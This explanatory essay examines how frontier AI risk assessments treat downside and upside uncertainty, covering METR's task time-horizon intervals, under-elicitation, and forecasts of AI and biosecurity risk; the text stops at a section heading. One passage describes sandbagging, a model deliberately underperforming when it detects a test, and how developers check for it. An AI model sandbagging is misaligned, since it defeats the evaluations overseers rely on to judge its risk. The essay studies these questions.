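# Downside and upside tails in frontier AI risk assessments

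## What it means to treat the two tails unequally

A frontier AI risk assessment is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model, or an outside evaluator, judges how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm. Such harms include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and sabotage by the model inside an organisation that relies on it. There are few or no past cases, so the writers combine test results with judgement, and they usually say something about how unsure they are.

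A frontier AI model may turn out to be much more dangerous than its assessors think, or much less. An even-handed assessment weighs both possibilities in proportion to the evidence. A lopsided one gives one possibility too much or too little weight, or leaves it out. Some lopsidedness is a mistake and some is what a careful assessor should do, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which.

### What an assessment states, and who writes it

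Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote a pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4 that includes the usual capability estimate, risk rating and confidence level (Anthropic, 2025). It judged the model unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". The company was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It gave no probability because its staff did not think they understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

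A writer may be quite sure of a model's capability but unsure of its risk, or the other way round. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of harmful events combined with their severity, and it treats capability scores only as inputs to a risk estimate. A very capable model behind strong safeguards might pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can download.

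Ratings in words also make it hard to tell whether the downside tail has been counted. The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". "Low" might be the middle of a wide range, or it might already include a margin for bad surprises. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk as a probability distribution, but also as a single word such as "moderate", which doesn't show either tail.

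Developers write most of these documents themselves. A system card comes out with each new model and mainly reports test results. Anthropic's risk reports, which the company expects to publish every three to six months, also cover its safeguards and the models it runs only internally. Developers that sign the EU code commit to sending a comparable report to the EU's AI Office before they place a model on the market. Outsiders sometimes review these documents, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers part of a later Anthropic report. The reviewers worked from the company's text alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The best-informed people thus tend to work for the company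 that wants to release the model, which is a reason to check how they handle uncertainty but not evidence that they handle it badly.

### Medians, intervals and tails

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. (METR publishes such estimates with error bars.) Her central estimate is normally the median, the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. She may put a 90% interval around it, a range she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. The tails are the parts of the distribution far from the median. If the distribution stretches further on one side of the median than on the other, it is skewed.

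Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that a machine-learning system should ideally signal high uncertainty neither too often nor too seldom. The same ideal applies to people. About ninety of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the true value, but that count doesn't show how the misses are split between the two sides. If all ten misses fall above the upper bound, the forecaster has the right overall miss rate but sets the intervals too low.

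Here the *downside tail* is the set of outcomes in which a model proves much more dangerous than the central estimate, and the *upside tail* is the set in which it proves much less dangerous. An investor might use "upside" in the opposite sense, for a model that did far better than expected, but a more capable model can generally do more harm. On a chart with capability on the vertical axis, the downside tail is therefore at the top. Standards do not settle the usage, since ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, counts positive effects of uncertainty as risk too, a choice that many experts reject, as Touzet and colleagues note.

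Some uncertainty comes from missing information, and repeated trials would not average it out. An issue brief from CSET gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of a star, that person might answer 1/3. The one side known to have a star supports a probability of only 1/6, which the brief calls Belief. As many as four sides could have a star, which allows a probability of up to 4/6, which it calls Plausibility. The gap between the two figures is ignorance, and looking at more sides would shrink it. The gap is lopsided around 1/3 if measured by subtraction, since the upper figure is twice as far away as the lower one, but not if measured by division, since each is a factor of two away. Almost every interval in AI risk raises the question of whether it is lopsided, and the answer depends first on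 the scale and only then on anyone's bias.

### Belief, caution and reporting

An *asymmetric belief* is a probability distribution with a longer tail on one side. It is a claim about the world that evidence can support or refute. If past models often exceeded forecasts and rarely fell short of them, a longer tail on the high side is correct.

*Asymmetric caution* is about action. Someone may hold a perfectly even belief and still respond to one tail more than the other, because the two possible errors differ in cost. The rule behind this is short. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. If the developer adds safeguards and the model was harmless, the cost is that of a false alarm, *F*. If the developer does nothing and the model was dangerous, the cost is that of a missed danger, *M*. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and doing nothing an expected cost of *pM*.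 Acting is cheaper when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act once danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, she should act once the probability of danger passes 10%. At 15%, she should add safeguards, which is consistent with believing that the model is probably harmless.

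The rule assumes that the safeguards work completely. If they would prevent only half the harm, the same reasoning raises the threshold from 10% to about 18%. The rule also leaves out the option of running more tests first, which is often the sensible choice. The ratio of nine is a value judgement, which capability tests can't provide.

*One-sided reporting* means giving one bound and omitting the other, or giving both and then telling the reader to disregard one. A writer can have honest reasons for doing this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) quotes OpenAI as stating that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". This is a reasonable description of how tests work, but as a statement of uncertainty it is incomplete, because it leaves open how far above the score the true capability might be.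 As an easy remedy, CSET suggests asking how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur, and separately how strong the evidence is that it will not.

Problems arise when an evaluator adjusts a probability to allow for the harm of being wrong. Suppose she believes the chance of danger is 4% but reports 12% to be on the safe side. The decision-maker considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for acting is 10%, and she acts on the report. Caution has then been applied twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. If the evaluator always triples her figures, the decision-maker in effect acts at a true probability of 3.3%, which would suit someone who considers a missed danger 29 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be right, but nobody chose it, and somebody should argue for it openly if it is to be used. An evaluator can just as easily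 make the opposite error by lowering a probability because she expects management to overreact.

### Why more uncertainty can raise a rating

An example shows how biased an even-handed evaluator can appear. Suppose an evaluator's median for the task length is 4 hours, with a 90% interval of 1 to 16 hours, and the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the task length follows a normal distribution. The interval is symmetric as a ratio, since 16 is four times the median and 1 is a quarter of it, but it extends 12 hours above the median and only 3 below.

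Now she learns that her tests are less reliable than she thought. She doesn't know in which direction they err, so she widens the interval by a factor of two at each end, to between half an hour and 32 hours.

| | 90% interval of 1 to 16 hours | 90% interval of 0.5 to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Mean | 5.7 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Chance of exceeding 16 hours | 5% | 14% |
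| Chance of exceeding 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of exceeding 2 hours | 79% | 71% |
| Chance of exceeding 1 hour | 95% | 86% |

Widening the interval leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean by more than half, because the long values she now takes seriously are very long, while the short ones cannot go below zero. The mean of a lognormal with median *m* and log-scale spread *σ* is *m* × e^(*σ*²/2), and *σ* rises from about 0.84 to about 1.26.

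Suppose that 16 hours is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. Suppose also that missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should act once the chance of having crossed the threshold reaches 10%. On the narrower estimate that chance is 5%, and the developer carries on. On the wider one it is 14%, and the developer should add the safeguards. This change doesn't require a higher estimate of the model's typical ability or unequal treatment of the interval's two ends, so a higher risk rating after uncertainty grows need not be a sign of bias.

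With the threshold at 2 hours, below the median, the same widening instead lowers the chance of having crossed it from 79% to 71%. Widening a distribution evenly around a fixed median moves every such probability toward 50%, raising small ones and lowering large ones. With a low threshold, greater uncertainty can even tip a decision toward leaving things as they are. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed danger, the bar for acting is 75%, and the widening takes the probability from above it to below. The arithmetic therefore doesn't justify letting uncertainty push ratings up in *both* kinds of case, and someone who does so is applying caution or is biased.

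Much also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. If she had kept the mean at 5.7 hours while widening the distribution, the median would have had to fall to about 2.6 hours. The chance of exceeding 16 hours would still have risen, but only to about 7%, below the 10% bar. An assessment that reports "more uncertainty" without saying whether the median, the mean or neither stayed fixed omits something that can decide the outcome.

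Most published risk ratings start at "low" or "very low", so they have more room to rise than to fall. A probability estimate of 1% can be too low by ten percentage points, but it can't be too high by more than one. It is therefore no surprise when a rating rises. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. We can't tell from the direction of that change alone whether belief, caution or simply new evidence led to it.

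### Why test errors often lean one way

The evaluator in the example did not know which way her tests erred, but evaluators often have some idea. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, whereas failures prove little unless there are many of them. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim of absence as a one-sided statistical test, which uses the number of independent trials and successes to determine whether an evaluator can conclude that the model's true success rate is below a stated safety threshold. If a model fails every trial, it takes 29 trials to conclude, with the customary 5% risk of error, that its success rate is under 10%, and 299 trials to conclude that it is under 1%. Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several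 widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims that went with them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

More trials would not fix *under-elicitation*, the failure of testers to draw out all that a model can do. A model's score depends on its instructions, tools, surrounding software and computing time, and testers who set these up badly will underestimate what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did on certain agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. In its pilot report, Anthropic said it was not highly confident in its elicitation on three tests of sabotage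 ability and thought better prompting could noticeably improve the scores. But it added that light additional training on similar tasks had brought no practically significant gain with slightly earlier models.

Outsiders can seldom judge how serious the problem is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulated what eight developers had reported about their methods. It lists techniques such as repeated attempts, added tools and versions of the model that do not refuse requests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A forum critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accuses the three leading companies of under-eliciting too. Their fuller disclosure does not rebut this, because a company can list many techniques and still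 apply them weakly.

The format of a test can matter as much as the effort put into it. OpenAI gave its model o3 an easy version of a virology test, with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's maker later required the models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably hit its ceiling. A reader of the original result would have concluded that this danger had stopped growing.

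Models also improve after release, as users attach better tools or give them more computing time. The original score may have been right when it was measured, but for a release decision these later gains matter as much as an initial underestimate, because the model will be in use for months. The EU code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The first two are reasons to assume the risk is higher than measured. Past accuracy could count in either direction, and a developer whose earlier warnings had mostly not come true could in principle use it to argue for a smaller margin.

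A model might also perform worse on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers now check for this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a 24-hour review before the company began using the model internally. The review included checks for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic thought sandbagging was very unlikely in the older Opus 4. The company had trained it hard to perform well, and the model's measured reliability fitted a slow upward trend across earlier models, so a faked result would have required a sudden jump in real ability and the skill to hide it. That argument was reasonable for a model that often failed at long tasks, but it weakens as models become more capable.

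Some errors instead make a model look more capable than it is. If test questions leaked into the training data, a model can score well from memory. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that system cards sometimes disclose this. A high score also may not carry over to messy practical work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict either usefulness or risk. Tests therefore do tend to understate what a model could do under better conditions, but it is much less clear that they understate the likelihood of serious harm.

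An ordinary error bar on a test score typically reflects only chance variation between questions or runs. It can be symmetric even when the errors it omits mostly make the score understate the model's capability. An evaluator who knows this should raise her central estimate, lengthen the upper side of her interval, or both. She should also say which she has done, because a reader who has heard that scores are "only a lower bound" may otherwise make the same correction again.

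### Four checks

The same four questions apply to any assessment, from a single error bar to a rating for a whole company.

1. **How does the upper ratio of the interval compare with the lower?** Divide the upper bound by the median, and the median by the lower bound. For 4 hours with an interval of 1 to 16, both answers are 4, and the interval is even on a ratio scale. For 4 hours with an interval of 1 to 40 the answers are 10 and 4, and the writer owes the reader a reason for the longer upper side.
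2. **What share of outcomes fell beyond each bound?** With well-placed 90% intervals, about 5% of true values should land above and 5% below. This is the only check that compares beliefs with reality, and it needs many resolved cases. Among twenty good forecasts there is a 36% chance that none at all lands above the upper bound.
3. **Which way do ratings move when uncertainty grows?** A rise is what the arithmetic predicts if the threshold lies above the median, and a fall if it lies below. Movement against the prediction needs another explanation, such as deliberate caution or fresh evidence about the model.
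4. **Does the text discount one bound?** The numbers may be even while the words around them tell readers to take only one end seriously. What matters then is whether the writer gives a reason, and whether she would accept the same reason at the other end.

Nobody appears to have published a count, across developers, of how often risk assessments stretch, omit or discount one bound. The closest work is a comparison by Reed and colleagues, who scored three reports from spring 2025 against a 28-item standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports included some version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The sample is small, and they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Simula, a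 Norwegian research centre, compared Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's system cards on transparency and on whether outsiders could reproduce the results, but its published summary contains no tally of bounds.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which reviewed fairness tests of AI hiring tools, found that 21 of 28 reported sets of results were point estimates with no measure of variability. If frontier risk assessments are similar, the first two checks will often be impossible, and readers will have to rely on how the ratings change and how the writers word them.

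## METR's error bars on how long a task AI can complete

METR reports its estimates as a *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Length is again measured in human working time, and a model that can do a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that they are 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, partly because models process images poorly.

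### From timed tasks to an interval

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures a task's length. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

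The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of success probability against task length:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length, and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which that probability is one half. METR picks the *h* and *β* that best fit the passes and failures.

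METR calculates the interval by resampling its suite, which contains about 80 families of similar tasks. It draws families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as it started with. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve to get a new horizon. The published interval is the middle 95% of the horizons from many such rounds. It therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It does not include uncertainty about the human times or the shape of the curve.

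METR's recent intervals look like this, with the ratios that the first of the four checks asks for:

| Model and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 14.5h | 6h to 98h | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected March 2026 | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 5.5 | 2.3 |
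| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), May 2026 | 16h or more | 8.5h to 55h | 3.4 or less | 1.9 or more |

According to the METR author, the error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, so the lopsidedness is recent. For Mythos Preview, "16 hours or more" describes the central estimate, and the interval still allows for a horizon of 8.5 hours. Because the central estimate is given as a minimum, the ratios in that row are only limits. If the estimate was about 22 hours, the interval extends by about the same factor in each direction.

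### Missing failures

To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. When it tested Opus 4.5, it had plenty of short tasks but only 14 that took people eight hours or more. The January suite has more long tasks, but still only five of 16 hours or more. A random draw sometimes leaves out most of the long tasks that a model failed. Few failures then remain to pull the curve down, so the fitted midpoint can shift far toward longer tasks. A draw can't shift it equally far toward shorter tasks, because most of the dozens of shorter tasks that the model solved stay in the sample.

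The upper bound depends on only a few tasks, as Opus 4.5 shows. METR also gave the model an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, meaning it should succeed on 80% of tasks of that length. Together with its 50% horizon, this implies a *β* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model should solve about 43% of 8-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. If its 50% horizon were 20 hours, with the same slope, the figures would be about 63% and 50%, a difference of roughly 20 percentage points, or three tasks out of 14.

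No task in the suite comes near 98 hours, the first upper bound for Opus 4.6, so that number comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to distrust such extensions. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Beyond 30 hours, the relationship could be flat again or unusually steep, and the present data can't show which.

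If it is flat, a long upper error bar would be justified even without the shortage of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a case for this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. A model that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might then make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

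### What METR said about the upper bound

When METR published the figure for Opus 4.5, it said it did not think the high upper bound reflected the model's actual capabilities. It attributed the high bound to the suite having too few long tasks to cap the estimate with confidence. METR said it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon of 20 hours or more, citing its experience of interacting with the model, the model's performance on specific tasks (some of them outside the suite) and its benchmark scores.

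The shortage of long tasks explains why the bound came out high, but it isn't evidence that the true horizon is low, so an evaluator with nothing else to go on should say she doesn't know. The judgement has to rest on the other grounds, which resampling can't take into account. METR was combining a noisy measurement with other things it knew, as a careful forecaster should.

The author quoted earlier insisted that METR was serious about its error bars, and said he had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He could still doubt a horizon of 20 hours, but this statement gives readers a different impression of how seriously to take the interval.

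The task suite METR adopted in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.2 times. If the central estimate stayed near five hours, the new upper bound was between 11 and 12 hours, well short of 20.

This supports METR's judgement, but it isn't an independent replication, because 155 tasks appear in both suites, out of 170 in the old one and 228 in the new (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026). The next model's results also support METR's judgement. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put the newer model's horizon at about 12 hours after correction. If Opus 4.5 had already been at 20 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been much worse at long tasks than its predecessor, and nobody who used both models seems to have reported that.

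The choice between the original upper bound and a lower one could have changed a decision. If 16 hours is again the capability threshold and the upper half of the distribution is roughly lognormal, the first interval implies about a 5% chance that Opus 4.5 was past the threshold. An upper bound of 2.3 times the same estimate implies about a 0.2% chance. A developer who considered a missed danger 29 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the chance is at least 3.3%, so they would add safeguards at 5% but not at 0.2%.

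METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the larger suite nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve so much of it that it barely distinguishes between them. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Even after correction, the upper bound on the length of task it could complete was 5.5 times the estimate.

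By then METR could not simply have repeated its remark about Opus 4.5, because some of the outside evidence now pointed to longer horizons. Cotra cites AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured horizons suggested. They make the 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6 harder to dismiss, but they don't show that its horizon was that long on METR's kind of task, because the projects were very precisely specified, which suits AI agents.

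### Did the lower bound get the same scrutiny?

METR's remark didn't address the lower bound of 1h 49m, but there was an informal case against that bound too. Opus 4.5 had the highest horizon METR had published up to then, yet a horizon of 1h 49m would have placed it below METR's central estimate of around 2h 17m for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison.

The case is weaker than the one against 20 hours, because a task suite that overstated Opus 4.5's figure would probably have overstated GPT-5's too.

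METR examined the low side more thoroughly in March 2026, when one of its researchers tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. The work followed the discovery that the fitting program mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, according to METR. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. Its upper bound fell by a third, and its lower bound by only about an eighth.

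The researcher then tried other defensible choices. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon too. Other people have since found changes that would raise it:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 down 40%, most models within 5–10% |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% |
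| Correct for noise in the task lengths | Down about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Count failed human attempts | Up 28–47% |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very short tasks. A logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of such failures, so fitting it to them flattens the whole curve and moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR's researcher showed this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9.

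Alternative curves that handle such failures better also raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Under these curves, the model looks more dependable on short tasks and less able on long ones. That may not reassure someone worried about an attack made of many short steps that all have to work.

The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The researcher concluded that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

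Noise in the task lengths raises the estimated horizon. About 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones that METR has overestimated, so a model that solves them seems able to complete longer tasks than it can. The researcher estimated the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the data, which raised the horizon, and extrapolating back to a data set with no noise. This method is very uncertain.

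Each of these changes alone leaves the Opus 4.6 estimate inside its published interval, but two together can move it to the lower edge. Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise gave horizons between 5h 9m and 5h 36m across four versions of the curve, compared with a published lower bound of about 5h 18m. Each of those estimates would also have its own interval, which would extend lower still.

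The change that raises horizons is to count attempts by people who tried a task and failed, which METR ignores. If someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take more than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting such attempts raised horizons by 28–47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR's author had already answered this objection, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. If that is right, the increase is too large. At face value, it would roughly cancel a 30% reduction for noise.

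The low side did get scrutiny, but later and in a different way. For Opus 4.5, METR told readers not to believe the upper end of its interval. For Opus 4.6, a METR researcher gave reasons why the whole estimate might be too high, but left the interval unchanged. Neither gave readers a reason to think the lower bound was too pessimistic about the model's ability, and the March results suggest that it may not have been low enough.

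METR's decision to discount the 20-hour upper bound was sound on the evidence it had in December 2025. It published both bounds and explained its reasons, and results from the larger task suite supported its judgement. But its reporting was incomplete because it didn't replace the bound it discounted. Readers could tell that METR would be surprised by a horizon of 20 hours, but not whether it would be surprised by 10. A statement such as "we think there is a 5% chance that the horizon exceeds 12 hours" would have let others use the judgement and later score it. Only one case has been retested, so the second check, which counts how many outcomes fall beyond each bound, can't show whether METR generally makes such judgements well.

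### When the hard tasks run out

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." In the table of intervals, every upper bound is above 16 hours and every lower bound is below it. The suite could therefore still provide some evidence of how weak these models might be, but very little evidence of how strong they might be.

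METR took a quicker approach with the next model, Claude Mythos 5, running it on 38 of its hardest software tasks in the hope of establishing an upper bound. METR (2026) reported that it could not do so, and that the model had solved some tasks no public model had solved before. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread detailed instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, and because the results fitted the existing trend. As with Opus 4.5, METR relied on other evidence for an upper bound. This time it also said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

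By September, much of that other evidence came from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on its own knowledge of earlier models and trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests itself, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but outsiders now have less to check it against, and they will find it hardest to check how much more capable the model might be.

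METR published a replacement for the old chart on November 20, 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on the open-ended work. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A long horizon on tasks that a program can score may therefore overstate what a model could do in research that depends on judgement.

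*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that on the scorable tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is longer than any task in the previous suite. To keep the upper side of the interval from stretching again, METR needs many tasks well beyond that length that the models still fail. Even if its longest tasks were four times the current horizon, the best models would reach that length in about seven months at this rate.

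## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities compared with what happened

METR could check its doubts about one upper bound once it had a better task suite. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, and some numerical forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates. These forecasts are well suited to the second check, which measures the share of outcomes that fell beyond each bound.

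Many forecasters publish only a median or a single probability. A median lets readers see which side of it the outcome fell on, but not whether the forecaster had considered that outcome plausible.

### Biological risk

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute summarised the study in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

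The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The experts then estimated the risk again, assuming AI had reached a given ability by early 2026. When that ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025, only months after the survey.

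The 0.3% figure also suggests how little room the experts had left for this. For any one person, the overall risk is an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it:

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Here *q* is the probability that AI matches the virologists by early 2026, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't. Even if *r* is zero, *q* is at most 20%, and if *r* is 0.2%, *q* is about 8%. Medians across different people may not fit together exactly, but the result agrees with the late dates the participants gave.

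The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

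None of this shows that the experts were wrong about epidemics. Their forecasts for 2028 can't be checked yet, and one year's outcome will be only weak evidence of their accuracy. Even if the 1.5% forecast is right, there is a 98.5% chance that no such epidemic will happen that year.

In a later randomised trial, the research organisation Active Site measured how much language models help people with practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the result, and its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than they expected. They also thought that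 a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would correspond to only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak. The same people can therefore greatly underestimate a test score and somewhat overestimate the harm that it is supposed to indicate.

### A tournament from 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, on subjects from AI to nuclear war. Of its 172 questions, 38 have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

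| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, but most of their probabilities weren't extreme. The experts gave one result 43.5%, so it was hardly a miss. If each figure is the probability of a result at least this good, only the olympiad result would fall above the upper bound of a 90% interval, and only for the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%.

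The participants expected much faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount and the experts' was 60 times. The explanation for their errors about AI therefore has to be something about AI, or about the few benchmarks the organisers chose, rather than general pessimism about technology.

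The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on catastrophic risk, so this accuracy does not show whose views on that risk to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the existing trend. An assessor who wants a central estimate for next year's benchmark score might do as well by extending the trend as by asking one expert. But the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual.

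### The continuing expert panel

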